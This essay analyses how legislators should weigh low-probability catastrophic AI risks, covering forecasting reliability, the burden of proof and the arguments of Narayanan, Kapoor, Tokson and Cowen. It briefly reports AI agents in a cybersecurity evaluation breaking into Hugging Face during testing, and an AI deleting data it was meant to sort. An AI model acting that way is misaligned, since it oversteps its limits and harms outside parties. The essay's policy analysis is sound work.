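# Low-probability catastrophic risks from advanced AI: how policy should weigh them, and whether trust is a reason not to act

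## Risk, uncertainty and the choice before legislators

Catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that highly capable AI systems cause harm on a very large scale. For instance, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or AI systems might act outside human direction in ways that people cannot easily stop or correct, which researchers call loss of control. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how likely such a disaster is. Legislators still have to decide what to do, because leaving the law as it stands is also a decision.

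In the United States that decision is still open in early December 2026. In September President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Several bills and drafts that would impose compulsory rules are circulating in Congress, and lawmakers have not settled which parts could pass. Most of these proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

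### Catastrophic and existential risk

Legislators choose how much harm counts as "very large" when they draft a law. California's 2025 law SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier text of the bill set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and no scientific finding favours 50 over 100. Because the definition counts single incidents, it excludes harm that builds up across thousands of small events, however large the total.

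Existential risk, the extreme end of catastrophic risk, is the chance that humanity goes extinct, or survives but permanently loses its prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who restated it in *Existential Risk* (2013). The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe in this sense only if it comes early.

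This extreme differs from the rest in whether recovery is possible. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) calls a risk "endurable" if its victims can rebuild or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it annihilates or irreversibly cripples them. An event that kills more than 50 people is terrible but endurable for a society.

So an argument about one kind of risk may fail for the other. For example, some advise waiting for a first disaster and then legislating on what it teaches. That advice is at least coherent for a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, because investigators can find the cause and Congress can write a better law than it could have written beforehand. After human extinction, nobody would be left to legislate. Nobody could collect damages or an insurance payout either, whereas a court can make a company pay for a ruined power grid and an insurer can price the chance of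 one. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect. Estimates of extinction risk therefore lack the outside check that insurance premiums and betting odds give, to some extent, on estimates of ordinary disasters.

*Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, 2025) advised policymakers to focus mostly on more urgent harms, arguing that AI capable of threatening humanity looked remote. Even if that is right, it is not an argument against a law aimed at an attack that kills 60 people, because such an attack doesn't require superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Nor can the law be defended by arguing that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice to prevent it, because that argument depends on the loss of every later generation, which such an attack would not cause.

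### Known odds, unknown odds and expected value

Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly than most people do. They call a decision "under risk" when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, and "under uncertainty" when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. A bet on a fair die is a decision under risk, while buying a ten-year-old car is a decision under uncertainty, because the buyer can check breakdown records for the model but doesn't know how the last owner drove the car.

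Under deep uncertainty, the possible outcomes are roughly known, but no one can justify probabilities for them to all reasonable parties. A seventeen-year-old choosing a trade that has to last forty years faces this problem. The trade may thrive, shrink or vanish. Well-informed people will give her quite different odds, and no record shows which of them is right.

There is no sharp boundary between these categories. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that known probabilities belong almost entirely to textbook cases such as dice and coins. He holds that nearly every real decision is made under uncertainty, and that people who treat one as a decision under risk have chosen to simplify it. *Risk and uncertainty*, a forum essay that questions the dichotomy, quotes a passage on cases with too many unique features to group with earlier ones,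 such as a new type of virus. People can still form an estimate in such a case, but they have no objective basis for judging it.

Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. An estimate like this is a subjective probability, which expresses one person's degree of confidence rather than an observed frequency. AI catastrophe is therefore a "risk" in the everyday sense of a chance of harm, but not in the decision theorist's sense, which requires known probabilities. Much of the policy dispute is about what follows from this difference.

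One thing people do with probabilities, whether measured or subjective, is multiply. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Engineers have worked this way at least since a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, and in many disciplines "risk" now simply means an expected loss, such as the statistically expected number of deaths, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose an accident would kill 50,000 people, its chance in any year is one in a thousand, and a safety rule would halve that chance:

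- Without the rule: 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 expected deaths a year
- With the rule: 0.0005 × 50,000 = 25 expected deaths a year

The rule saves 25 expected lives a year, a figure that a legislator can set against its cost. The 50 deaths a year are an average. Out of every thousand years, 999 would on average pass with no deaths and one would bring 50,000. Expected value treats that pattern as equal to 50 certain deaths every year, which some people find wrong. The whole calculation also depends on the probability of 0.001. Under deep uncertainty, one expert's estimate may be a hundred times larger than another's, and the calculation provides no basis for choosing between them.

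### The ladder of policy choices

Governments have more options than "regulate" and "don't regulate". In rough order of strictness:

1. No action. AI companies answer to the general law that covers any business, such as the law on fraud or negligence, and to nothing written for AI.

2. Voluntary commitments. Companies promise safeguards, and no legal penalty follows a broken promise. The White House accord is on this rung; its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

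3. Disclosure duties. Under SB 53 a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law lists the topics that the plan must cover. How safe is safe enough remains largely the developer's decision.

4. Mandatory audits. Somebody outside the company checks its work. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would set national standards for them, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

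5. A duty of care, with power to block or shut down a model. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Here the state can judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, and can stop a model if they are not. One House bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

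6. A halt to development. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Actual bills can combine several of these policy options. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), combines government testing and a power to block releases with something close to a partial halt. A federal body could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

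People who take the same danger seriously can support different restrictions, as Amodei and Casar do. On 30 November, Amodei called for independent safety testing and for government authority to block unsafe models, but he described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar answered that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams reported both positions in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

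Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Each measure below adds to the ones above it, at an extra cost, and reduces the danger further. In expected value, a measure pays for itself if its extra cost is less than $1 trillion times the yearly probability of catastrophe times the share of the danger it removes.

| Added measure | Extra cost per year | Extra share of the danger removed | Pays for itself above a yearly probability of |
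|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | $0.1 billion | 5% | 0.2% |
| Audits | $0.9 billion | 15% | 0.6% |
| A halt | $300 billion | 70% | about 43% |

Whether the risk is high enough to act on depends on the measure, because each measure has its own threshold. A disagreement over probability therefore matters to a vote only when a threshold lies between the two estimates. A senator who puts the yearly probability of catastrophe at 1% and a colleague who puts it at 30% disagree enormously about AI, but both should vote for audits and against a halt. A third legislator who puts it at 0.4% is much closer to the first senator's estimate, but should vote against audits.

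The thresholds also depend on the size of the loss. Someone thinking of extinction might count the catastrophe as a thousand times worse, and the halt would then be justified at a probability of about 0.04%. The senator at 1% would now favour it, though her estimate of the odds hasn't changed. The third column is equally open to dispute. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. If he is right, a halt in one country might remove far less than 70% of the danger, or even add to it. If it added to the danger, no probability would be high enough to justify it.

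### Burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who must show what before the state acts. Governments already place it differently for different goods. A drug company must show a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas most household products go on sale without permission, and an agency that wants one withdrawn must justify the withdrawal.

The proposals before Congress include both arrangements. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That puts the burden on the state, and the word "imminent" makes it hard to meet. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on the developer by requiring approval before release for the most advanced models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal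 AI charters would likewise require high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, expressed a similar idea in a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that developers "ought to be able to show they’ve done their homework".

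Legislators could take a middle course and require less than proof of safety. In September, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company can document those steps even when nobody can say how likely a disaster remains.

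Under deep uncertainty, who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome. It matters little when the evidence is good, because whoever bears the burden can usually meet it. The same inconclusive evidence can leave a model on the market if officials must prove danger, or keep it off if the developer must prove safety. A strict demand for proof of safety could keep out harmless models along with dangerous ones, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that no set of tests can rule out every harmful one. But developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, so officials who must prove danger may first need disclosure duties or audits to obtain it.

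The same issue comes up in the argument over whether to legislate. Some people hold that advocates of a law must first show that the danger is real. Others think that anyone who proposes to build something more capable than its makers should have to show that it is safe.

### Where the sides part

Some people who give catastrophic AI risk little weight in policy doubt the probabilities, either because they consider the estimates too unreliable to guide law or because the danger seems too remote or speculative to compete with present harms. Others trust developers, institutions or the ordinary course of events to avert a disaster, without checking that they will. A third group thinks regulation is the greater danger.

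The precautionary case for acting is that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. The cost-benefit case is that even a modest probability, multiplied by a large enough loss, justifies paying for some protection.

These positions differ on how likely a catastrophe is, whether companies and governments have earned the trust people put in them, and whether policy can wait for better evidence.

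## The case that the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

The fullest argument for keeping the estimates out of lawmaking is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2024 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil). They object to governments relying on these probabilities, because a legislator who restricts what people may do has to explain the probability behind the restriction, and in their view nobody can explain these ones. They accept that people can sensibly assign probabilities to one-off events, and they don't object to scholars or companies forecasting AI disasters.

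### Past cases, theories and track records

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to past cases, to a theory, or to her own record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

To price a driver's policy, insurers look at past accidents among similar drivers, a set of cases called the reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. In 2015, someone estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, at countries that withdrew from international agreements, or at forced currency conversions. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor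 reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. A poker player can calculate her chance of completing a flush without having seen the same hand before, because she knows what is in the deck. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Scientists can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. No comparable theory exists for the future of AI, which depends on inventions and on how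 governments and companies behave. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

A forecaster who cannot explain her estimate may still deserve belief if she has usually been right. But skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Someone who has called many elections correctly gains no authority to predict that aliens will land next year. Extinction forecasts also take decades to check, and nobody could check one that came true. Researchers have tried to avoid the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, which worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, including one on COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would work for extinction risk, because forecasters with little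 evidence may simply guess that others will stay close to the last published median.

### The scoring thought experiment

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the forecasters' past scores could not show which of them to trust, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating very small risks.

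Two scores are common for grading forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If an event with a true chance of one in a million does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% loses about 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score, which is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in scores due to luck.

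In the thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, but reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that F scores better than G?

1. G makes an error only when the true probability is below 1%, which happens in one forecast out of a hundred.
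2. On those forecasts, F's average advantage is roughly 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.01², or 0.0001, on the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all forecasts, the advantage shrinks a hundredfold, to about 0.0001 and 0.000001.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. After N forecasts, the average score still has random error of about √(0.1/N).
5. F's lead becomes visible only when that error is much smaller than the lead. This takes about 1/0.01⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a hundred million, and about 1/0.01⁶ under the Brier score, or a trillion.

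At ten forecasts a day, a hundred million would take about 27,000 years.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, since their forecasts would be identical 99 times in 100. By similar arithmetic, telling them apart would then take roughly a hundred thousand questions under either score, and only about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A contest devoted to rare events could therefore expose a forecaster like G. The lack of cases similar to an AI catastrophe is a more serious obstacle than the scoring, because the contest would need questions that somebody could check, and a person who is good at estimating rare floods or bank failures may have no special insight into AI.

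Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons to expect forecasters to exaggerate the risk. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. Suppose she thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01% or 1%. Her best report is the average, about 0.34%, which is more than thirty times the middle value. They suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people mean by her true belief. The average is the right number for calculating an expected value, however, so the incentive produces no error in that case.

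The objection about who makes the forecasts is harder to answer. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting circles overlap with communities that already worry about extinction. A few elections would expose a pollster's consistent bias, but no event exposes a bias in forecasts of extinction. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove the bias if most of the forecasters share it.

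### Do rough numbers still help?

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that the forecasters have more evidence than this. Extinction by AI may be unprecedented, but he divides it into three components that each have some precedent: the development of AI that surpasses people in general ability, the failure to align that AI with human goals, and the destruction of a species displaced by a more capable one. Machines already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data. Humans and invasive animals have wiped out many species. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each component and multiply the three.

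Multiplying also compounds the uncertainty. Suppose reasonable estimates for each component run from 5% to 50% (the figures are invented):

- Low estimate: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%
- High estimate: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

A tenfold disagreement about each component becomes a thousandfold disagreement about the whole. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. Tokson's method does show where two people disagree, which a single number can't, and further research might narrow the range of estimates for one of the components. But his examples mostly show that a component is possible. An AI system deleting a file is evidence that misalignment happens, but it is little evidence of how often a far more capable system would be misaligned in a way that people couldn't correct.

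Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, offered a different defence in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that everyone who argues about policy makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Numbers let people compare their views and record how they change. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Some commentators were still writing then that it would not happen.

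One of her own examples shows, perhaps more clearly than she intended, that numbers let readers catch inconsistencies they could not catch if each estimate were just "very unlikely". She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the present estimate, so that estimate must be at least ten times the one in a million the sceptic gives.

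Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this. They favour forecasts of AI's economic effects and of its performance on well-chosen tests, because people can check those. A question about Ukraine also had an answer within months. Hickman says that the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying the events that might precede a catastrophe. So probabilities can help officials decide what to watch for and make an adviser's views consistent, but a legislator still wouldn't know from either use whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%.

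### Legitimacy and the burden of evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the political premise that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In their private lives, people can act on probabilities they cannot justify, but a legislator who restricted others on that basis would violate this premise. A government that bans the release of an open model, one whose files anyone can download and run, owes an explanation to the company and to everyone who would have used the model.

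They conclude from this premise that the burden of evidence falls on advocates of restrictions, who must defend their high estimates against the charge of bias because they use them to limit freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the danger, but they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and don't discuss them. They would demand the same defense from anyone who used low estimates to justify restrictions.

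Tokson objects that the premise, if taken seriously, would invalidate "a massive swath of current laws and regulations". Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the danger. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater, but he thinks a non-trivial chance of catastrophe can justify precaution without precise odds. He recommends choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad (maximin).

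A narrower premise would avoid most of Tokson's objection. It might require people to agree that a danger exists, but not on how large it is. Reasonable people disagree about the right speed limit, for example, but none of them doubts that crashes kill. Much existing law would meet this requirement, and a restriction based only on the fear of extinction by AI would still fail it. But the narrower premise would no longer support the argument against many AI laws now under discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the risk of bioweapons real, though they doubt that restricting AI is the best defence. Someone can support a law to reduce that risk without believing in superintelligence.

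The premise also leaves out people who never agreed to bear the risk. A developer may reasonably object to a licence requirement, but so may a person who thinks AI could kill her object to the developer's project. Siding with the developer requires the further claim that state interference is worse than danger from a private company. Many liberals believe this, but others can reasonably reject it.

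By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were making the point more cautiously. They accepted that people can debate how much justification matters, and asked policymakers to "attempt to avoid" restrictions that people could reasonably reject. They also observed that some opponents of California's unsuccessful 2024 AI safety bill had no commercial interest in it and thought the government was exceeding its authority. This is evidence that such laws meet principled resistance, which legislators have reason to care about even if they think it is mistaken.

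### Resilience in place of restriction

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments respond to the danger with policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They advised governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they considered unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and promised to explain why in later work.

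*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI may transform society, but over decades, as organisations learn to use it, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its makers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar uncertainty in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to pay for research and collect evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

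Their main proposal is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from a shock whatever its source. For example, some fraudulent emails trick employees into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, so requiring it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against the fraud whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, the corresponding measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling access to dangerous materials.

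Narayanan and Kapoor describe several kinds of resilience policy as "no regret", because they expect them to help however AI develops:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building expertise in government, funding research on risks and requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems
- setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report harmful events and protecting whistleblowers

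They also favour spreading AI more widely, through competition and the release of open models, so that defenders have access to it and no single company or regulator controls it. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend it and want governments to be ready to change course.

They oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open models. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If only a few companies could build advanced models, most products would depend on the same models and share their weaknesses. Computer worms spread quickly in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The theft of one company's model could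 also defeat the whole policy.

So their position allows many legal requirements. Transparency and incident reporting are disclosure duties, and in 2026 they listed auditing among the measures that people on both sides support. Their argument applies to licensing, blocking powers and halts.

They became more specific about restrictions after the journalist Derek Thompson discussed their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, he agreed with them about the economy but thought that AI's unpredictable new capabilities justified extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), identifies three marks of an extraordinary measure: it acts on harm that people anticipate but have not yet seen, it limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, or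 it bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

This sliding scale leaves room for some precaution. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare, and say that limiting access to the most advanced models "might be helpful in the short run". But they think open models are only months behind, so any time gained would be short. They also ask advocates of stronger measures where they would stop. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

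Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the federal government has done little of it. A restriction on a few companies is much easier to impose. They answer that a restriction without resilience would leave the country badly exposed once somebody found a cheaper way to train models. That is a good reason to fund resilience, but a legislator who cannot get it funded still has to decide whether a restriction that brings a few months' delay is better than nothing.

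### Do restrictions raise the risk?

In a comment on the 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions are likely to increase the risk from AI if nobody can estimate that risk. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should also help if it is high.

Policymakers can know that a measure reduces a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as a driver doesn't need accident statistics to know that working brakes make her safer. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore defend their claim about restrictions by describing how restrictions could backfire, without offering a probability. But they also write that it is uncertain whether policy choices will raise or lower the risks, and then conclude that, with limited exceptions, nonproliferation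 makes the risks worse in the long run. Their evidence includes past cases such as the Windows worms. If such cases can support a judgement about whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, advocates of restriction can use history in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons show that restrictions might backfire, but not that they probably would.

Englander's other question exposes a gap in the 2024 recommendation, which tests a policy only against the possibility that the danger is small. The 2025 essay partly closes this gap by asking for policies that do no harm if their main assumptions prove wrong. Releasing open models doesn't clearly pass that test, as the essay acknowledges. Its safeguard is a readiness to change course, but no government can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

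Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that even a reliable probability of doom would not be enough, because a legislator also needs to know how much difference a law would make. For asteroids, scientists can estimate the risk without intervention and then estimate how much a deflection mission would change it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. The same difficulty applies to claims that restrictions would make things worse.

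Events in 2026 have somewhat challenged both sides' arguments. The evaluation group METR later reported that in July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, because the Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that restrictions could weaken defenders in this way.

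The attack is also a problem for their account of misalignment. They argued that a system that pursues its instructions in harmful ways would fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But these agents harmed an outside company while they were still being tested. Better defences at Hugging Face might have limited the harm, but the agents were still supposed to be under their developer's control, and a rule on how developers isolate models during tests would have applied before the attack reached anyone else. Such a rule restricts the party responsible for the danger and responds to harm that has already occurred, so by the standards of their May essay it would need less justification than a ban on releasing open models.

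Shortly before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Narayanan restated the general view in a keynote on 9 July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He called the "normal technology" framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". His written summary gives the possible example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't losing sleep over it. The exception matters for policy because a government that relies on changing course later has to recognise a discontinuity in time to respond.

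## The case that the danger is too remote or speculative to count

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing laws on probability estimates that nobody can defend. Other commentators go further and give the danger little weight whatever the estimates. Some think a catastrophe is very unlikely, while others would set the danger aside even if it were more likely.

### Nobody can foresee what AI will do

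The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can predict the effects of a technology as important as AI. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution, he points out that when printing began, no one had any real idea what the press would bring. The press made the scientific revolution possible and perhaps contributed to the Wars of Religion. People were no better at foreseeing the effects of fire or fossil fuels. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

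He also explains why thoughtful people reason their way into expecting doom. They can easily describe the end of the world, but they can't predict how millions of people would adapt to a new technology. So the longer someone reasons about an unknown future, the more pessimistic she becomes, whether or not that future is dangerous.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would be comforted by being unable to predict what it would do.

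Alexander wasn't sure how Cowen got from ignorance to a low probability. One of his guesses was that Cowen was relying on the record of inventions, since people have made about a hundred major ones since farming began and none has killed everyone. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out each time. Counting inventions gives a risk near 0% and counting successor species gives one near 100%, so choosing either reference class requires an argument.

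Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Alexander answers that the number of futures depends on how finely we divide them. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, and anyone who keeps adding to the list can push the probability of extinction below 1% without learning anything about the ship.

Alexander's own rule has the same fault. He says someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But then "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" would each get 50%, which adds up to 150%. So total uncertainty doesn't support a high probability any more than a low one.

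The total probability of extinction may not be low even if every scenario is unlikely, as Cowen says, because many different sequences of events could cause it. Similarly, a homeowner buys insurance against fire from any cause, even though she can't foresee how one might start, and faulty wiring, a candle and a neighbour's barbecue are each unlikely to start one.

Alexander's last guess was a rule that unproven dangers count as zero. Cowen doesn't say this, but the writer Freddie deBoer comes close in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. He will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when people can show him the effects now. History gives him some support, since eminent scientists also made wild predictions about the Human Genome Project. His rule would filter out a lot of hype, but nobody who followed it could prevent the first disaster of its kind. Alexander recalls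 doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic who found no studies on whether the virus spread between people and announced that there was no evidence that it did, although they also had no evidence that it didn't.

The charge of fallacy is fair to only part of Cowen's essay. He does move from "no one can foresee" to "distant possibility" without much argument. But he expects a great deal of disruption and never says that everything will be fine. He favors going ahead because he thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to stand still, and a country that holds back will face the upheaval without the benefits of AI. Alexander doesn't address this argument in any of his guesses.

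One weakness of the comparison is that most of the proposals before Congress, such as audits, lie between standing still and the "plunge" that Cowen recommends. He also relies on his expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, but he can't foresee that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He doesn't treat the danger as zero either, since he has funded research on alignment.

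Cowen doesn't appear to have softened his view since. In March 2026 he argued in The Free Press that the government should not slow AI down, because America's enemies would not slow down. He has also challenged people who fear a catastrophe to back their forecasts with trades. If they are right, signs of trouble should move markets before the disaster, and a profit would give their warnings some credibility. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* describes a few such trades. Fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped to lift the share price of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and someone who expects more hacking could buy protection against defaults by regional banks, but a bet on extinction could not pay out because nobody would be left to pay it.

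Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia, and that it paid off well. That profit is evidence that they were right about how capable AI would become, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can control AI. Cowen's challenge is also hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay, because traders can't price effects that no one can foresee.

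### The record of past alarms

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists disasters that people expected industrial technology to bring: nuclear war, a poisoned wasteland, mass starvation from overpopulation, and a planet too hot for human life. The article concedes that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning, but it finds a common pattern in how such fears spread. Since civilisation has survived all these predictions, a legislator might reasonably treat the next warning as probably another false alarm.

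The record is better evidence about the people who raise alarms than about the danger, because even a fairly likely disaster may not happen. Twenty-four space shuttle missions returned safely before Challenger exploded in 1986. The philosopher Huw Price recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79), so the clean record was almost no help in deciding between two figures that differed a thousandfold.

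Extinction adds a further problem, because only survivors can look back. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each face ten dangers:

- If each danger has a 1% chance of destroying a civilisation, about 904 survive.
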